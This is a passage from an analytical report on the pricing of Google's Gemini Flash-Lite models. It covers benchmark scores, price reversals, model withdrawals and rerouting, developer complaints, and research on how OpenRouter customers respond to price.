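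The score has fallen from 34 in March because Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index, not because the model became worse. Scores are comparable only within one version of the index. The March version, 4.0, included several tests that suited Flash-Lite. LLMBase's *Google Models* lists 77.2% on IFBench, a test of following instructions, and 65.3% on reasoning over long documents. The model did much worse on agentic tests, scoring 31.3% on using tools in a customer-service setting and 24.2% on command-line work. The Decoder reported at the launch that tool use had barely improved over 2.5 Flash-Lite.

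In June, Artificial Analysis gave agentic work more weight and dropped IFBench because the best models had become too hard to tell apart on it. The November version, 5.0.1, has nine tests, and none of the seven tests LLMBase lists remains in its March form. In one test, the model works on business projects with thousands of source files and may take up to 500 turns per task. Others involve changing the code of open-source projects or running scientific work from a command line.

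The change affected Flash-Lite's rank as well as its score. In October, Artificial Analysis scored the model 16 on an earlier version of the index, above the median of 13 for its price class. At that time, it cost $0.06 per task and wrote 54 million tokens in total. By November it wrote 40% fewer tokens but cost three times as much per task. The tasks had become longer, and Artificial Analysis now weights them.

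The 19 cents seems to be mostly the cost of input tokens. At $1.50 per million, the 32.4 million output tokens cost $48.60. The index has about 6,250 runs, counting repeats, so output averages less than a cent per run. Almost half of the runs are short knowledge questions, which account for only 15% of the score. Most of the score comes from a small number of long agentic tasks.

Flash-Lite's low token use partly makes up for its higher price. A model that wrote the median 97.1 million tokens at $0.50 per million, OpenAI's output price for GPT-6 Luna, would cost $48.55 for output, almost the same as Flash-Lite. With the same input, it would still be cheaper overall, since its input would cost $0.10 per million tokens against Flash-Lite's $0.25. But a low token count isn't always a sign of efficiency, because a model that gives up on a hard coding task after a few turns also writes few tokens.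 Flash-Lite's score of 6 suggests that it fails most of these tasks.

### 3.5 Flash-Lite and current rivals

Google DeepMind claims a better ratio of price to performance for 3.5 Flash-Lite than for 3.1 Flash-Lite. That can be true even if the bill rises, as long as performance improves by more. For 3.5 Flash-Lite to cost less, it must produce under 60% as many output tokens as 3.1 Flash-Lite if input costs are ignored, and under 58% with one input token per output token. This condition is easier than the one 3.1 Flash-Lite had to meet in March, but it is nearly impossible to meet in the moderation job, where 3.5 Flash-Lite would have to return its verdict in two tokens instead of 20.

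Cheaper rivals have scored well on the harder tests. In June, Artificial Analysis found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 per task and scored 44, two points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August, Willison reported that Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, had the same score as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 20 on the November version, more than three times Flash-Lite's score.

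Open-weight models can lose some of their price advantage by using more tokens. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models, and up to ten times as many on simple knowledge questions. DeepSeek's off-peak output price is 60% below Flash-Lite's, so on output alone it would cost more if it used more than 2.5 times as many tokens. However, the Nous study covers an older generation of models, and it found that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models reasoned very briefly.

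Flash-Lite's best result is its speed. In May, Artificial Analysis placed it among the models that no other model beat on both speed and score.

### When the cheaper model costs more

A model with a lower posted price can cost more to use. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on nine sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding, science questions and open-ended chat, and compared the cost of every pair of models on each set. The model with the lower posted price cost more in 55 of the 252 comparisons, or 21.8%.

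Gemini 3 Flash cost $643 to run on all nine sets, compared with $527 for GPT-5.2, although Flash's posted price was 78% lower. The researchers computed posted price by adding the input and output rates. Flash even cost more than Google's 3.1 Pro on two of the nine sets, a coding test and a broad knowledge test. Among the small models, GPT-5 mini cost 43% more than Claude Haiku 4.5, although its posted price was less than half as high.

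Thinking tokens explain most of these reversals. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved one lottery problem using similar methods, but GPT-5.2 generated 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash generated 11,749. When the researchers excluded the cost of thinking tokens, the average number of reversals per set fell from 6.1 to 1.8.

In a revised version from May, Chen and colleagues extended the study to 12 sets of tasks, including agentic ones, and found reversals in 32% of comparisons. Some models took ten times as many turns as others on the same request. The number of thinking tokens also varied by a factor of up to 9.7 between runs of the same request, so a developer can't precisely predict what a single request will cost, even after testing it.

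The study did not include Flash-Lite, and the researchers set each model to reason at full capacity. Haiku 4.5 appears to have run without extended thinking, which partly explains its low cost. As Moon points out, the study also measures cost separately from quality, so a model that gives short, wrong answers looks cheap. Still, posted prices correctly ranked the models by measured cost in more than two thirds of comparisons, and they are probably more reliable for short tasks that involve little thinking.

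### The falling cost of a given score

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Epoch looked for the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

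Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from 21,024 posted prices, adjusted for the models' benchmark results. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the quality-adjusted price per token fell about 40% a year, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%. The average posted price of the models on sale rose about 7% a year over the same months, so the whole decline came from newer models being more capable.

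These findings are compatible with Google's price increases. Epoch's figures assume a buyer who wants a fixed score and switches to whichever model reaches it most cheaply. A developer who always buys the newest Flash-Lite stays with one company and gets a more capable model each time. Zhu found that new models usually launch at prices close to those of the models they surpass, and Google has likewise launched three Flash-Lite models at the price of an earlier Flash.

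In March 2026, a developer who needed 80% on GPQA Diamond could pay less by switching from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.1 Flash-Lite. A developer satisfied with 2.5 Flash-Lite's results would have paid more by switching to 3.1 Flash-Lite, the newest model in that tier.

According to Cameron's talk, larger models, more reasoning and agents with many turns also push up total spending, even as the cost of any fixed level of ability falls. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that hard new tasks are expensive at first, but argues that their cost soon falls.

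Simple work benefits less from falling costs than Epoch's headline rate suggests. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Cheap models have been able to handle moderation and labeling for some time, so the slower rate is probably the better guide for those tasks. Benchmark questions also get cheaper when models reason more briefly, but a 20-token moderation verdict can hardly get shorter. Input makes up 81% of 3.1 Flash-Lite's bill for the moderation job, and only a lower input price or caching would reduce that part.

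At Epoch's rate of decline, 4.7-fold a year, the job that costs $580 with 2.5 Flash-Lite would cost about $123 a year later. Before any thinking tokens, it costs $330 with GPT-5 nano and $238 with gpt-oss-120b at its March marketplace price. Prices for this kind of work have therefore fallen more slowly than Epoch's rate, and they have not fallen at Google.

Zhu also found that the quality-adjusted price per token didn't fall from January to July 2026, and could not establish a decline in the price per completed task over the whole period. This doesn't refute Epoch's estimate, because Zhu had usable data on only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch found to be the cheapest for some score.

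### What benchmarks miss about bulk work

The Intelligence Index includes little of the work for which Google recommends Flash-Lite. Artificial Analysis describes it as mainly an English text test and measures speech and other languages separately, so translation and transcription don't count toward the score. An average task in the index costs 19 cents, as much as 1,200 comments in the moderation job. A model's behavior over hundreds of turns is weak evidence of how it handles a single short request.

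The settings differ too. Artificial Analysis lists Flash-Lite as a reasoning model and measured an average wait of 8.1 seconds before its answer began. The maker of the dictation app Ottex reported in the Hacker News thread that Flash-Lite transcribed recordings of up to three minutes in a median of 1.4 to 3.5 seconds, up to 1.9 times as fast as 3 Flash. A company that needs quick replies would learn more from a test like Ottex's than from the index. Artificial Analysis also calculates costs without the Batch discount, which would halve the bill for work that can wait.

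The largest gap in the evidence is accuracy on a company's own material. Moving the moderation job from 2.5 to 3.1 Flash-Lite adds $970 a month. If a person has to correct each wrong verdict, at an assumed cost of five cents, the newer model would recover that amount by avoiding 19,400 errors a month, or one for every 515 comments. A small improvement in accuracy would therefore justify the higher price, but the rise from 22 to 34 on the Intelligence Index doesn't show whether the newer model is that much more accurate at moderation. To find out, the company would have to run both models on a few thousand comments that its staff have already judged, and compare errors as well as bills.

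## What developers paid when Google withdrew older models

A developer who keeps using an old, cheap model pays nothing extra when Google launches a more expensive one, unless Google withdraws the old one. A million of the example requests cost $320 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both before and after March 2026. If Google had closed that model in July, as developers then expected, the cheapest Gemini model left would have been 3.1 Flash-Lite, at $950 for the same requests.

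Google withdrew the 2.0 models, which cost the same as 2.5 Flash-Lite or less. It also stopped accepting new customers for 2.5 Flash-Lite, but existing customers could still use it in December at the old price.

### Shutdowns and rerouting

When Google withdraws a model, it either shuts the model down or reroutes requests to another one. After a shutdown, requests fail and the developer has to choose a replacement. After rerouting, requests keep working, but Google charges the other model's rates, so a developer who missed the notice might first learn of the change from the bill.

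The table lists the main withdrawals of low-cost and middle-tier models from the Gemini API in 2026. The dates come from Google's release notes and from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies those notes up to 3 December. The last two columns show what a million example requests cost at posted prices before and after the change.

| Date | Old model | Replacement | Before | After |
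|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 2.5 Flash-Lite (September 2025 preview) | 3.1 Flash-Lite | $320 | $950 |
| 1 June | 2.0 Flash-Lite | 3.1 Flash-Lite | $240 | $950 |
| 1 June | 2.0 Flash | 3.1 Flash-Lite | $320 | $950 |
| 8 October | 3.5 Flash | 3.6 Flash (rerouted) | $5,700 | $5,250 |
| 8 October | 3.7 Flash | 3.8 Flash (rerouted) | $2,625 | $2,625 |
| 1 December | 2.5 Flash | 3.5 Flash-Lite (rerouted) | $1,350 | $1,350 |
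| 1 December | 2.5 Pro | 3.8 Flash (rerouted) | $5,500 | $2,625, then $5,250 |

Developers who switched to Google's suggested replacements after the shutdowns paid much more, while rerouting left the posted price the same or lower. For the 2.0 models, Google suggested either 3.1 Flash-Lite or 3.5 Flash, which cost six times as much as 3.1 Flash-Lite. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* had listed a cheaper replacement for 2.0 Flash-Lite, 2.5 Flash-Lite. A developer who switched to it paid $320 instead of $240.

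An earlier withdrawal had not raised the price. When Google Cloud retired 1.5 Flash in September 2025, its *Model versions and lifecycle* recommended 2.0 Flash-Lite, which had the same posted price. That option ended in June 2026. Google's August price list still included the 2.0 models, but developers could no longer use them.

Rerouting can still raise a bill if the new model uses more tokens, as 3.8 Flash did in Artificial Analysis's tests. From 15 December, Google will send requests for the larger Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon. The two have the same rates, but Google warns that Carbon may use more thinking tokens on complex tasks.

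Rerouting does not guarantee that an application will keep working, either. Some programs write the first words of the model's answer for it to continue, and 3.5 Flash-Lite does not accept such requests. Google listed this and other incompatible changes on 2 November, which gave users of 2.5 Flash 29 days to adapt, while users of the 2.0 models had more than three months. Google announced the rerouting for 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash in its release notes on the day it took effect, only eight weeks after the release of 3.7 Flash.

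### The changing dates

Google postponed the Gemini 2.0 shutdown. In December 2025, it had promised to keep the models only until February 2026. Developers then heard that the models would be shut down on 31 March, and one asked in *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date* why Google's documentation now gave 1 June. Google shut the models down on 1 June.

The shutdown date for 2.5 Flash-Lite moved further. In December 2025, Google said the shutdown would come no earlier than July 2026, and developers were soon planning around 22 July. By mid-April, Google Cloud had postponed the retirement of all three main 2.5 models to 16 October. In May, its lifecycle page listed retirement as "not before" that date, but in July, Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* listed 16 October as the retirement date.

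By September, the Gemini API had no shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while Google Cloud listed 20 October, as a developer pointed out in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*. On 18 September, Google restricted the 2.5 models on the Gemini API to people who had already used them. It said the models were "not deprecated" and that the limit would preserve capacity for old and new applications.

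Google deprecated 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro on 2 November, 45 days after giving that assurance. On 1 December, Google repeated that 2.5 Flash-Lite was not deprecated and remained available through the API. Existing customers can still pay $0.10/$0.40, but after what happened to 2.5 Flash, they can't safely assume much more than a month's notice.

The situation on Google Cloud is less clear. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list no retirement of 2.5 Flash-Lite in October or November. One customer had received an email saying that 2.5 Flash would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" in October, which suggests Google planned to keep serving at least some customers after the official date.

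Google Cloud has often kept models longer than the Gemini API. The preview of 2.5 Flash-Lite closed on the Gemini API in March and the preview of 3.1 Flash-Lite in May, but both lasted until 9 July on Google Cloud. In mid-November, Google Cloud still supported 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash for delayed, half-price jobs, five weeks after Google began rerouting requests for them on the Gemini API.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite doesn't seem close to withdrawal. In May, Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* called 3.1 Flash-Lite "a stable, long-term model". Google Cloud made fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) generally available for it in October and included it in the half-price service in November. Its earliest retirement date on Google Cloud is 7 May 2027, about ten weeks before that of 3.5 Flash-Lite.

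Some customers face larger increases than the table shows. The developer who asked about the October date runs batch jobs on a fine-tuned 2.5 Flash-Lite, but according to Google's documentation, tuned Gemini 3 models did not support batch jobs. Moving from 2.5 Flash-Lite's Batch rate to 3.1 Flash-Lite's Standard rate would multiply the input price by five and the output price by 7.5, before any surcharge for tuning.

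The customer who received the email needed Google to process data in Canada, according to *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*. In August, the recommended Gemini 3 replacements were not available there. Google Cloud added 3.8 Flash in Canada on 9 November. From January, a million example requests will cost $5,775 there, including the regional surcharge, more than four times as much as with 2.5 Flash.

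Uncertainty about shutdown dates can also lead customers to drop a model before Google withdraws it. The voice-agent company Retell AI switched its users from 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash on 2 May, citing a 17 June shutdown that Google Cloud had already postponed to October. A customer, aamran, complained in *Why gemini 2.5 flash is removed?* that an agent with prompts written for the old model no longer worked properly.

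### A bill that was heading for €200

When a bill rises, the price is only one possible cause:

> bill = number of requests × tokens per request × price per token

In March, an independent developer with several image-analysis apps posted *Gemini API costs skyrocketed overnight (x4 in 3 days)* on Google's developer forum. The developer expected a monthly bill of about €200 instead of the usual €30 and blamed part of the increase on a "forced" move from 2.5 Flash-Lite to the preview of 3.1 Flash-Lite.

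The higher price of Flash-Lite can't explain the whole increase. Output rose most in price, but even if the whole €30 had gone on output from 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same usage would have cost €112.50 with the new model. The other €87.50 or more must have come from more requests, more tokens per request, a billing error, or a projection based on a few unusually expensive days.

The developer's daily figures are for another model, Gemini 3 Flash. Between 16 and 17 March, the daily cost rose from €1.96 to €4.39 (124%) while requests rose from about 409 to 556 (36%), so the cost per request rose by about 65%. The developer suspected that Google had quietly raised the price of 3 Flash, but Google's price lists show the same rates as at its launch.

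Thinking tokens are a more likely cause. At the exchange rate implied by the post, about 1,200 extra output tokens per request would account for the increase. The developer had tried to turn thinking off, and the visible answers had stayed the same length. But 3 Flash thinks at a high level by default, so if the setting didn't work, the extra reasoning would have raised the token counts and the bill without lengthening the answers. The developer also suspected a metering error, which would fit the same figures.

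The developer's post also said, wrongly, that Google would delete 2.5 Flash-Lite on 31 March. Google's notice covered only the September 2025 preview. The stable version stayed available, and anyone using the preview could have switched to it without paying 3.1 Flash-Lite's prices. The mistake was easy to make because the model names were similar, Google's notice recommended only 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the same date had appeared earlier for the 2.0 models. If 2.5 Flash-Lite was good enough for the apps, the developer could have kept paying the old price until at least December.

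### Text extraction and an enterprise contract

The team behind *Extend EOL for Gemini Flash cost-effective models* had a stronger case against the withdrawals. It used 2.0 Flash to read text from images, extract data and write summaries, none of which needed the model to think. In early 2026, it asked Google to keep the 2.0 models for another six to 12 months or until an equally cheap successor was ready. The team reported its own accuracy tests:

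| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Flash | 91% | 99% |
| 2.5 Flash | 91% | 96.5% |
| 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% |

On these figures, moving from a tuned 2.0 Flash to a tuned 2.5 Flash-Lite would keep the token price the same but produce five times as many errors. Moving to 2.5 Flash would produce three and a half times as many errors, and output would cost more than six times as much. The team didn't say how many documents it tested, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but it had good reason not to treat the newer models as direct replacements.

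Google shut down the 2.0 models two months later than the team had expected, but the team had wanted a much longer extension. It had also asked for a model priced at no more than $0.20/$0.60, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in March, cost $0.25/$1.50.

In the Hacker News thread about the March launch, a commenter described an enterprise contract they had priced in the summer of 2025 using 1.5 Flash rates. The contract would lose money on each unit of work with 3 Flash and barely break even with 2.5 Flash or 3.1 Flash-Lite. The example requests cost $240 with 1.5 Flash and $950 with 3.1 Flash-Lite, so if the contract had a similar mix of tokens, the higher prices alone could have roughly quadrupled its model costs.

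But the company took a risk by pricing the contract that way. As another commenter noted, 1.5 Flash was already about a year old, and Google retired it that September. The commenter gave no figures for request volume or token use, and the predicted loss on 3 Flash was hypothetical. If either model was good enough, the company could still have used 2.0 Flash-Lite at the 1.5 Flash price for three months after the comment, or 2.5 Flash-Lite for slightly more.

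These accounts show how a withdrawal can raise costs, but not how often it does. People with a problem are much more likely to post than people whose bills stayed the same. The forum could also miss serious cases, because large customers can complain privately to Google's sales staff and others may leave. Sudden failures attract more posts than price increases. In July, Google mistakenly cut off access to the 2.5 models months before their stated retirement date, which a staff member blamed on a configuration error. The resulting thread, *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, drew 22 replies, while the text-extraction request drew three.

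One Hacker News commenter welcomed the new price, saying that $0.25/$1.50 finally made it affordable to run a translation and compliance service handling 400 requests per second. It's impossible to say whether that reaction is more typical than the complaints without knowing how many developers use each model and what they switched from.

### Whether the old quality stayed at the old price

When the commenter with the enterprise contract complained, another replied that the same level of intelligence keeps getting cheaper and that people just want the newest models. The first commenter asked which cheaper Gemini model would match 2.5 Flash-Lite after its expected retirement in July.

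Existing customers could stay on 2.5 Flash-Lite and pay the same price for the same quality. It has remained at $0.10/$0.40, the launch price announced in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is now stable and generally available* (Kilpatrick and Gleicher, 2025).

New customers don't have that option on the Gemini API. The cheapest general Gemini model open to them is 3.1 Flash-Lite. Even at its Batch rate, it costs more than 2.5 Flash-Lite does at full price, and lower token use can't offset the higher price on input-heavy jobs such as labeling. Gemini models therefore fail the commenter's test for general bulk work.

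Google has two partial alternatives. It has offered the open-weight Gemma 4 through the Gemini API since April, and Google Cloud named it as a possible replacement for the 2.0 models. On 11 November, Google released Gemini Decision 1, which chooses between categories without producing output tokens. It could suit labeling and moderation if its input price is low enough, but it can't translate or summarize.

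The reply was right about the wider market. In March, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano cost less than 2.5 Flash-Lite. By October, the much newer GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 cost 9% more than 2.5 Flash-Lite for the example requests, not counting thinking tokens. A developer willing to change companies could probably get at least the old quality for about the old price.

A higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee better results on a particular job. 3.1 Flash-Lite beat 2.5 Flash on most of Google's launch tests, but in *Please don't discontinue Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2026), one developer wrote that it did not "even come close" to 2.5 Flash in their company's own tests. Another needed 2.5 Flash because it answered in 300 to 400 milliseconds from Australia, fast enough for a voice agent, while 3.5 Flash took about twice as long. Earlier, in *Please do not discontinue gemini-2.0-flash*, a team that used 2.0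 Flash to score text said it had found no other Google model as consistent.

Whether a replacement is worth looking for therefore depends on the size of the bill as well as the price. For the developer with the €30 bill, the March price change could add at most €82.50 a month, which might not cover a day of rewriting and testing prompts for another company's model. A site that moderates 100 million comments a month would pay $9,700 more with 3.1 than with 2.5 Flash-Lite, and could recover the cost of switching much sooner.

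## Usage data on how developers respond to price

Records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, suggest that developers use a model less when it costs more, but that quality often matters more to them than price. Estimates imply that tripling a model's price would reduce the number of tokens developers use by anywhere from about 6% to 70%. None of the studies isolates the effect of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's price in March 2026, and the tasks Google recommends Flash-Lite for seem to make up a small part of OpenRouter's traffic.

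### Price elasticity

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity sold divided by the percentage change in price. It is normally negative, but economists often drop the minus sign. Suppose a model costs $1.00 per million tokens and customers buy 100 billion tokens a month, for $100,000. If the price rises by 10% and the elasticity is 0.5, customers buy 5% fewer tokens and revenue rises to $104,500. If the elasticity is 2, they buy 20% fewer and revenue falls to $88,000. At an elasticity of 1, revenue stays about the same.

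Simple percentages don't work for large increases, since an elasticity of 1 and a price rise of 200% would imply losing twice the traffic the model had. Economists therefore usually work with ratios. With an elasticity of *e*,

> tokens after ÷ tokens before = (old price ÷ new price)^*e*

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite costs about three times as much as 2.5 Flash-Lite for ordinary work. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, tripling the price would cut token use to a third and leave revenue unchanged.

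### Share of tokens and share of spending

OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz analyzed about 100 trillion tokens of traffic, up to late 2025, in *State of AI* (2026). Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the most heavily used models and cost an average of $0.147 per million tokens. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much per token, but customers used about 55% more of it and spent about 21 times as much on it in total. A ranking by tokens therefore makes a cheap model look much more important than a ranking by revenue does.

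*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) examines OpenRouter records covering 380 trillion tokens. Agent requests, in which a model calls an outside tool, grew from almost nothing in 2024 to about half of all tokens by April 2026. Their share of spending grew more slowly because the price per token fell.

A low price doesn't guarantee traffic. Qwen 2 7B, a small open-weight model, cost about a third as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash but served roughly one six-thousandth as many tokens. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark score. Yet the open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose only from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, and was back at 25% by December. The researchers attribute the fall to closed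 xAI models such as Grok Code Fast 1, which the company marketed as fast and cheap.

Google's cheap models gained traffic on OpenRouter in 2025, though apparently not from the other leading models there. Demirer and colleagues compared usage in the 20 days before and after several launches. After Gemini 2.0 Flash launched in February 2025, total traffic grew roughly in line with the new model's traffic. Gemini 2.5 Flash also took little visible traffic from other popular models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, took its traffic almost one for one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cheap Gemini models may have made new applications affordable, but some of the new traffic could have come from developers who had previously bought directly from Google or another company.

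By December 2025, 2.0 Flash's share of OpenRouter's tokens was negligible, although Google had not raised its price. *State of AI* shows that new 2.0 Flash users in every monthly group left quickly, while about 40% of those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it five months later. Some 2.0 Flash users probably moved to newer Gemini models, so Google may have lost fewer customers than these figures suggest. Since a model can lose its traffic without a price increase, a fall in 2.5 Flash-Lite's traffic after March 2026 would be weak evidence that developers were reacting to price.

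### Three ways to estimate the response

The simplest method is to plot each model's price against its usage. *State of AI* does this and finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. This figure is a poor guide to what would happen if Google raised a price, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more users, which hides the effect of price.

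Demirer and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing hosts that sell the same open-weight model at different prices. They used 32,539 observations, each recording one host's tokens for one model on one day. The estimated elasticity was 0.55 when they ignored which model each host was selling, 1.08 when they compared hosts of the same model, and 1.11 when they also allowed for lasting differences between hosts. They call these estimates preliminary.

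The 1.11 estimate is probably too high for Flash-Lite. Developers who leave an expensive host can get the same open-weight model from another host, but only Google runs Flash-Lite. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host, partly by price, unless the customer picks one, so some of the measured response comes from the software rather than from developers.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, compare different models, adjusting for benchmark results, speed, context window and developer. Their main estimate, based on weekly data on 261 models from February 2024 to May 2026, is an elasticity of about 0.7. They also tracked closed models after their developers changed the posted price, which gave an elasticity of 0.87, with a 95% range of 0.36 to 1.49.

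The next table applies each estimate to a tripled price.

| What the researchers compared | Elasticity | Tokens left | Revenue, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, no adjustment for quality | 0.05 to 0.07 | 93% to 95% | 2.8 |
| Different models, adjusted for quality | 0.7 | 46% | 1.4 |
| Closed models before and after a price change | 0.87 (0.36 to 1.49) | 38% (19% to 67%) | 1.2 (0.6 to 2.0) |
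| Different hosts of the same model | 1.11 | 30% | 0.9 |

The before-and-after comparison comes closest to showing the effect of a price rise, but its range includes both a doubling of revenue and a fall of about 40%.

The prices companies charge also suggest that 0.7 may be too low. If the elasticity is below 1, a company can raise its price and take in more money while serving fewer tokens, so a company maximizing profit would already have done so. Zhang and colleagues calculate from the margins they could observe on open-weight models that the elasticity would be between about 1.4 and 2 if prices were profit-maximizing. But a company might charge less than the most profitable price to win customers.

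Google's repricing of 2.5 Flash in mid-2025 was close to a test of how developers respond to price. The study's monthly price snapshots first show the change in late July. The model's average price roughly tripled, and unlike in March 2026, the increase applied to a model that developers were already using. The estimate of 0.87 pools price changes across closed models, so it doesn't measure the response to this increase alone.

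### How much quality can offset a higher price

Zhang and colleagues' main estimate is that a one-standard-deviation improvement in measured capability multiplies a model's share of tokens by about 15. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid for input stayed near $1 per million tokens during 2025, while the median benchmark score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Developers mostly used the progress to get better models rather than lower prices.

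A second version of the estimate by Zhang and colleagues, which measures capability with the Intelligence Index, allows a rough comparison of two Flash-Lite models. In this version, a model's share of tokens rises with the cube of its score and falls with its price to the power of 0.84. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 34 and 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 22, so for work on which the new model costs three times as much,

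> expected share of 3.1 ÷ expected share of 2.5 = (34 ÷ 22)^3 ÷ 3^0.84 = 3.7 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 1.5

If the two models were otherwise identical, 3.1 Flash-Lite would attract about one and a half times as much traffic as the older model despite its higher price. That figure probably overstates its advantage for simple work, because half of OpenRouter's classified tokens go to programming, where capability matters most. Improving capability by one standard deviation multiplies a model's share by about 21 in programming, six in translation and less than two in trivia.

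Translation is the only one of OpenRouter's 12 categories that clearly matches a job Google recommends for Flash-Lite, and it accounts for 0.9% of classified tokens. OpenRouter has no category for moderation, data extraction or transcription. According to Demirer and colleagues, translation customers in late 2025 used models with the lowest average scores of any category and paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimization customers. The translation average is between the input prices of 2.5 Flash-Lite ($0.10) and 3.1 Flash-Lite ($0.25), so the average translation customer would have paid about 50% more for input by switching to 3.1 Flash-Lite.

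Translation customers also keep old models for longer than programming customers do. Zhang and colleagues found that in 2026, models more than a year old handled 12% of translation tokens but only 0.2% of programming tokens. Among the most capable models, a typical model's share of programming halves in nine weeks, while its share of translation does not decline in the first year. A more expensive new model may therefore have little effect on translation customers until Google withdraws the old one.

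### How easily customers can switch

A developer on OpenRouter can change models by editing one line of code. Borri and colleagues report that the average account has used more than five models, and that 70% of users buy from at least two providers. They estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's token use. Its records don't include companies that buy directly from Google Cloud, often on negotiated terms.

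Those companies probably switch less. Demirer and colleagues also had data on firms that buy models through Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. In mid-2025, just over half of these firms used only one model in a given month, and for most of the others, a single model made up more than 90% of usage. Azure sold a narrower range of models than OpenRouter, which may explain part of the difference.

Even on OpenRouter, customers take time to switch models. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that demand for an improved model settles within a few weeks of its launch. Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of the adjustment to a change in the market takes five and a half weeks. A customer has to test a new model and adapt its own software before saving anything, and that work pays off sooner for a company with heavy traffic. Flash-Lite's largest customers may therefore have the strongest reason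 to leave after a price rise, even if their contracts and existing systems slow them down.

Moving a long conversation to another model has a further cost if the new model doesn't have the history cached. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) describes an experiment that sent the same history to a DeepSeek model that had it cached and a Qwen model that did not. At 100,000 tokens, the history took up 1.38 times as many tokens on the Qwen model, and Qwen's input price was about 20 times DeepSeek's cached rate. Qwen was 44% cheaper than DeepSeek when neither had the text cached. The cost of losing the cache could keep an agent with a long history on its current model, but it matters much less for labeling or translating short, separate texts.

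Consumers may be more sensitive to price. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey that asked 69 paying ChatGPT users about a hypothetical 25% price rise. About 44% said they would keep their plan, 22% would downgrade, 20% would switch to a competitor, and 15% would stop using AI tools. If the last two groups left, the elasticity of paid subscriptions would be about 1.4, not counting the downgrades. But people don't always do what they say in surveys, and monthly subscribers are a poor guide to how companies that pay by the token respond to price.

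### The March and July prices

The traffic data in *State of AI* and in the paper by Demirer and colleagues end before 3.1 Flash-Lite came out. Borri and colleagues use records up to April 2026 to study stock returns. Zhang and colleagues follow the market until October 2026 and report averages across many models. None of these studies compares the traffic of 2.5, 3.1 and 3.5 Flash-Lite with that of cheap rivals before and after March or July.

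Such a comparison would still not isolate the effect of price. Google launched a more expensive model in March and kept selling the old one at the old price, so developers were choosing between two products rather than reacting to a higher price for the same one. Other companies' launches and price cuts can also shift usage. Zhang and colleagues found that leading models face a comparable new rival more than once every two weeks. In July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% nine days after Google launched 3.5 Flash-Lite. From mid-May 2026 onward, the study's OpenRouter figures also list only the 50 largest models individually each day, so a small model can drop out of the data as it loses traffic.

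The shutdown of the 2.0 models on 1 June would make a better test, because their users had to move. Someone using 2.0 Flash-Lite could pay roughly four times as much for 3.1 Flash-Lite, pay about a third more for 2.5 Flash-Lite, or switch to another company. If records of individual accounts, like those Borri and colleagues used, extended past June, they could show how many users chose each option.

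## Google's serving costs and its stated plans for high-volume work

In February 2026, a month before Google launched Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, its parent company Alphabet told investors that the unit cost of serving Gemini had fallen 78% during 2025. Google then charged 2.5 to 3.75 times as much per token for the new model as for 2.5 Flash-Lite. A general rise in serving costs can't explain the higher price, although 3.1 Flash-Lite may cost more to run than the older model. Alphabet doesn't publish the cost, revenue or traffic of any single model, so outsiders have to judge the price from company-wide figures and from what Google does next.

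### What Alphabet has disclosed

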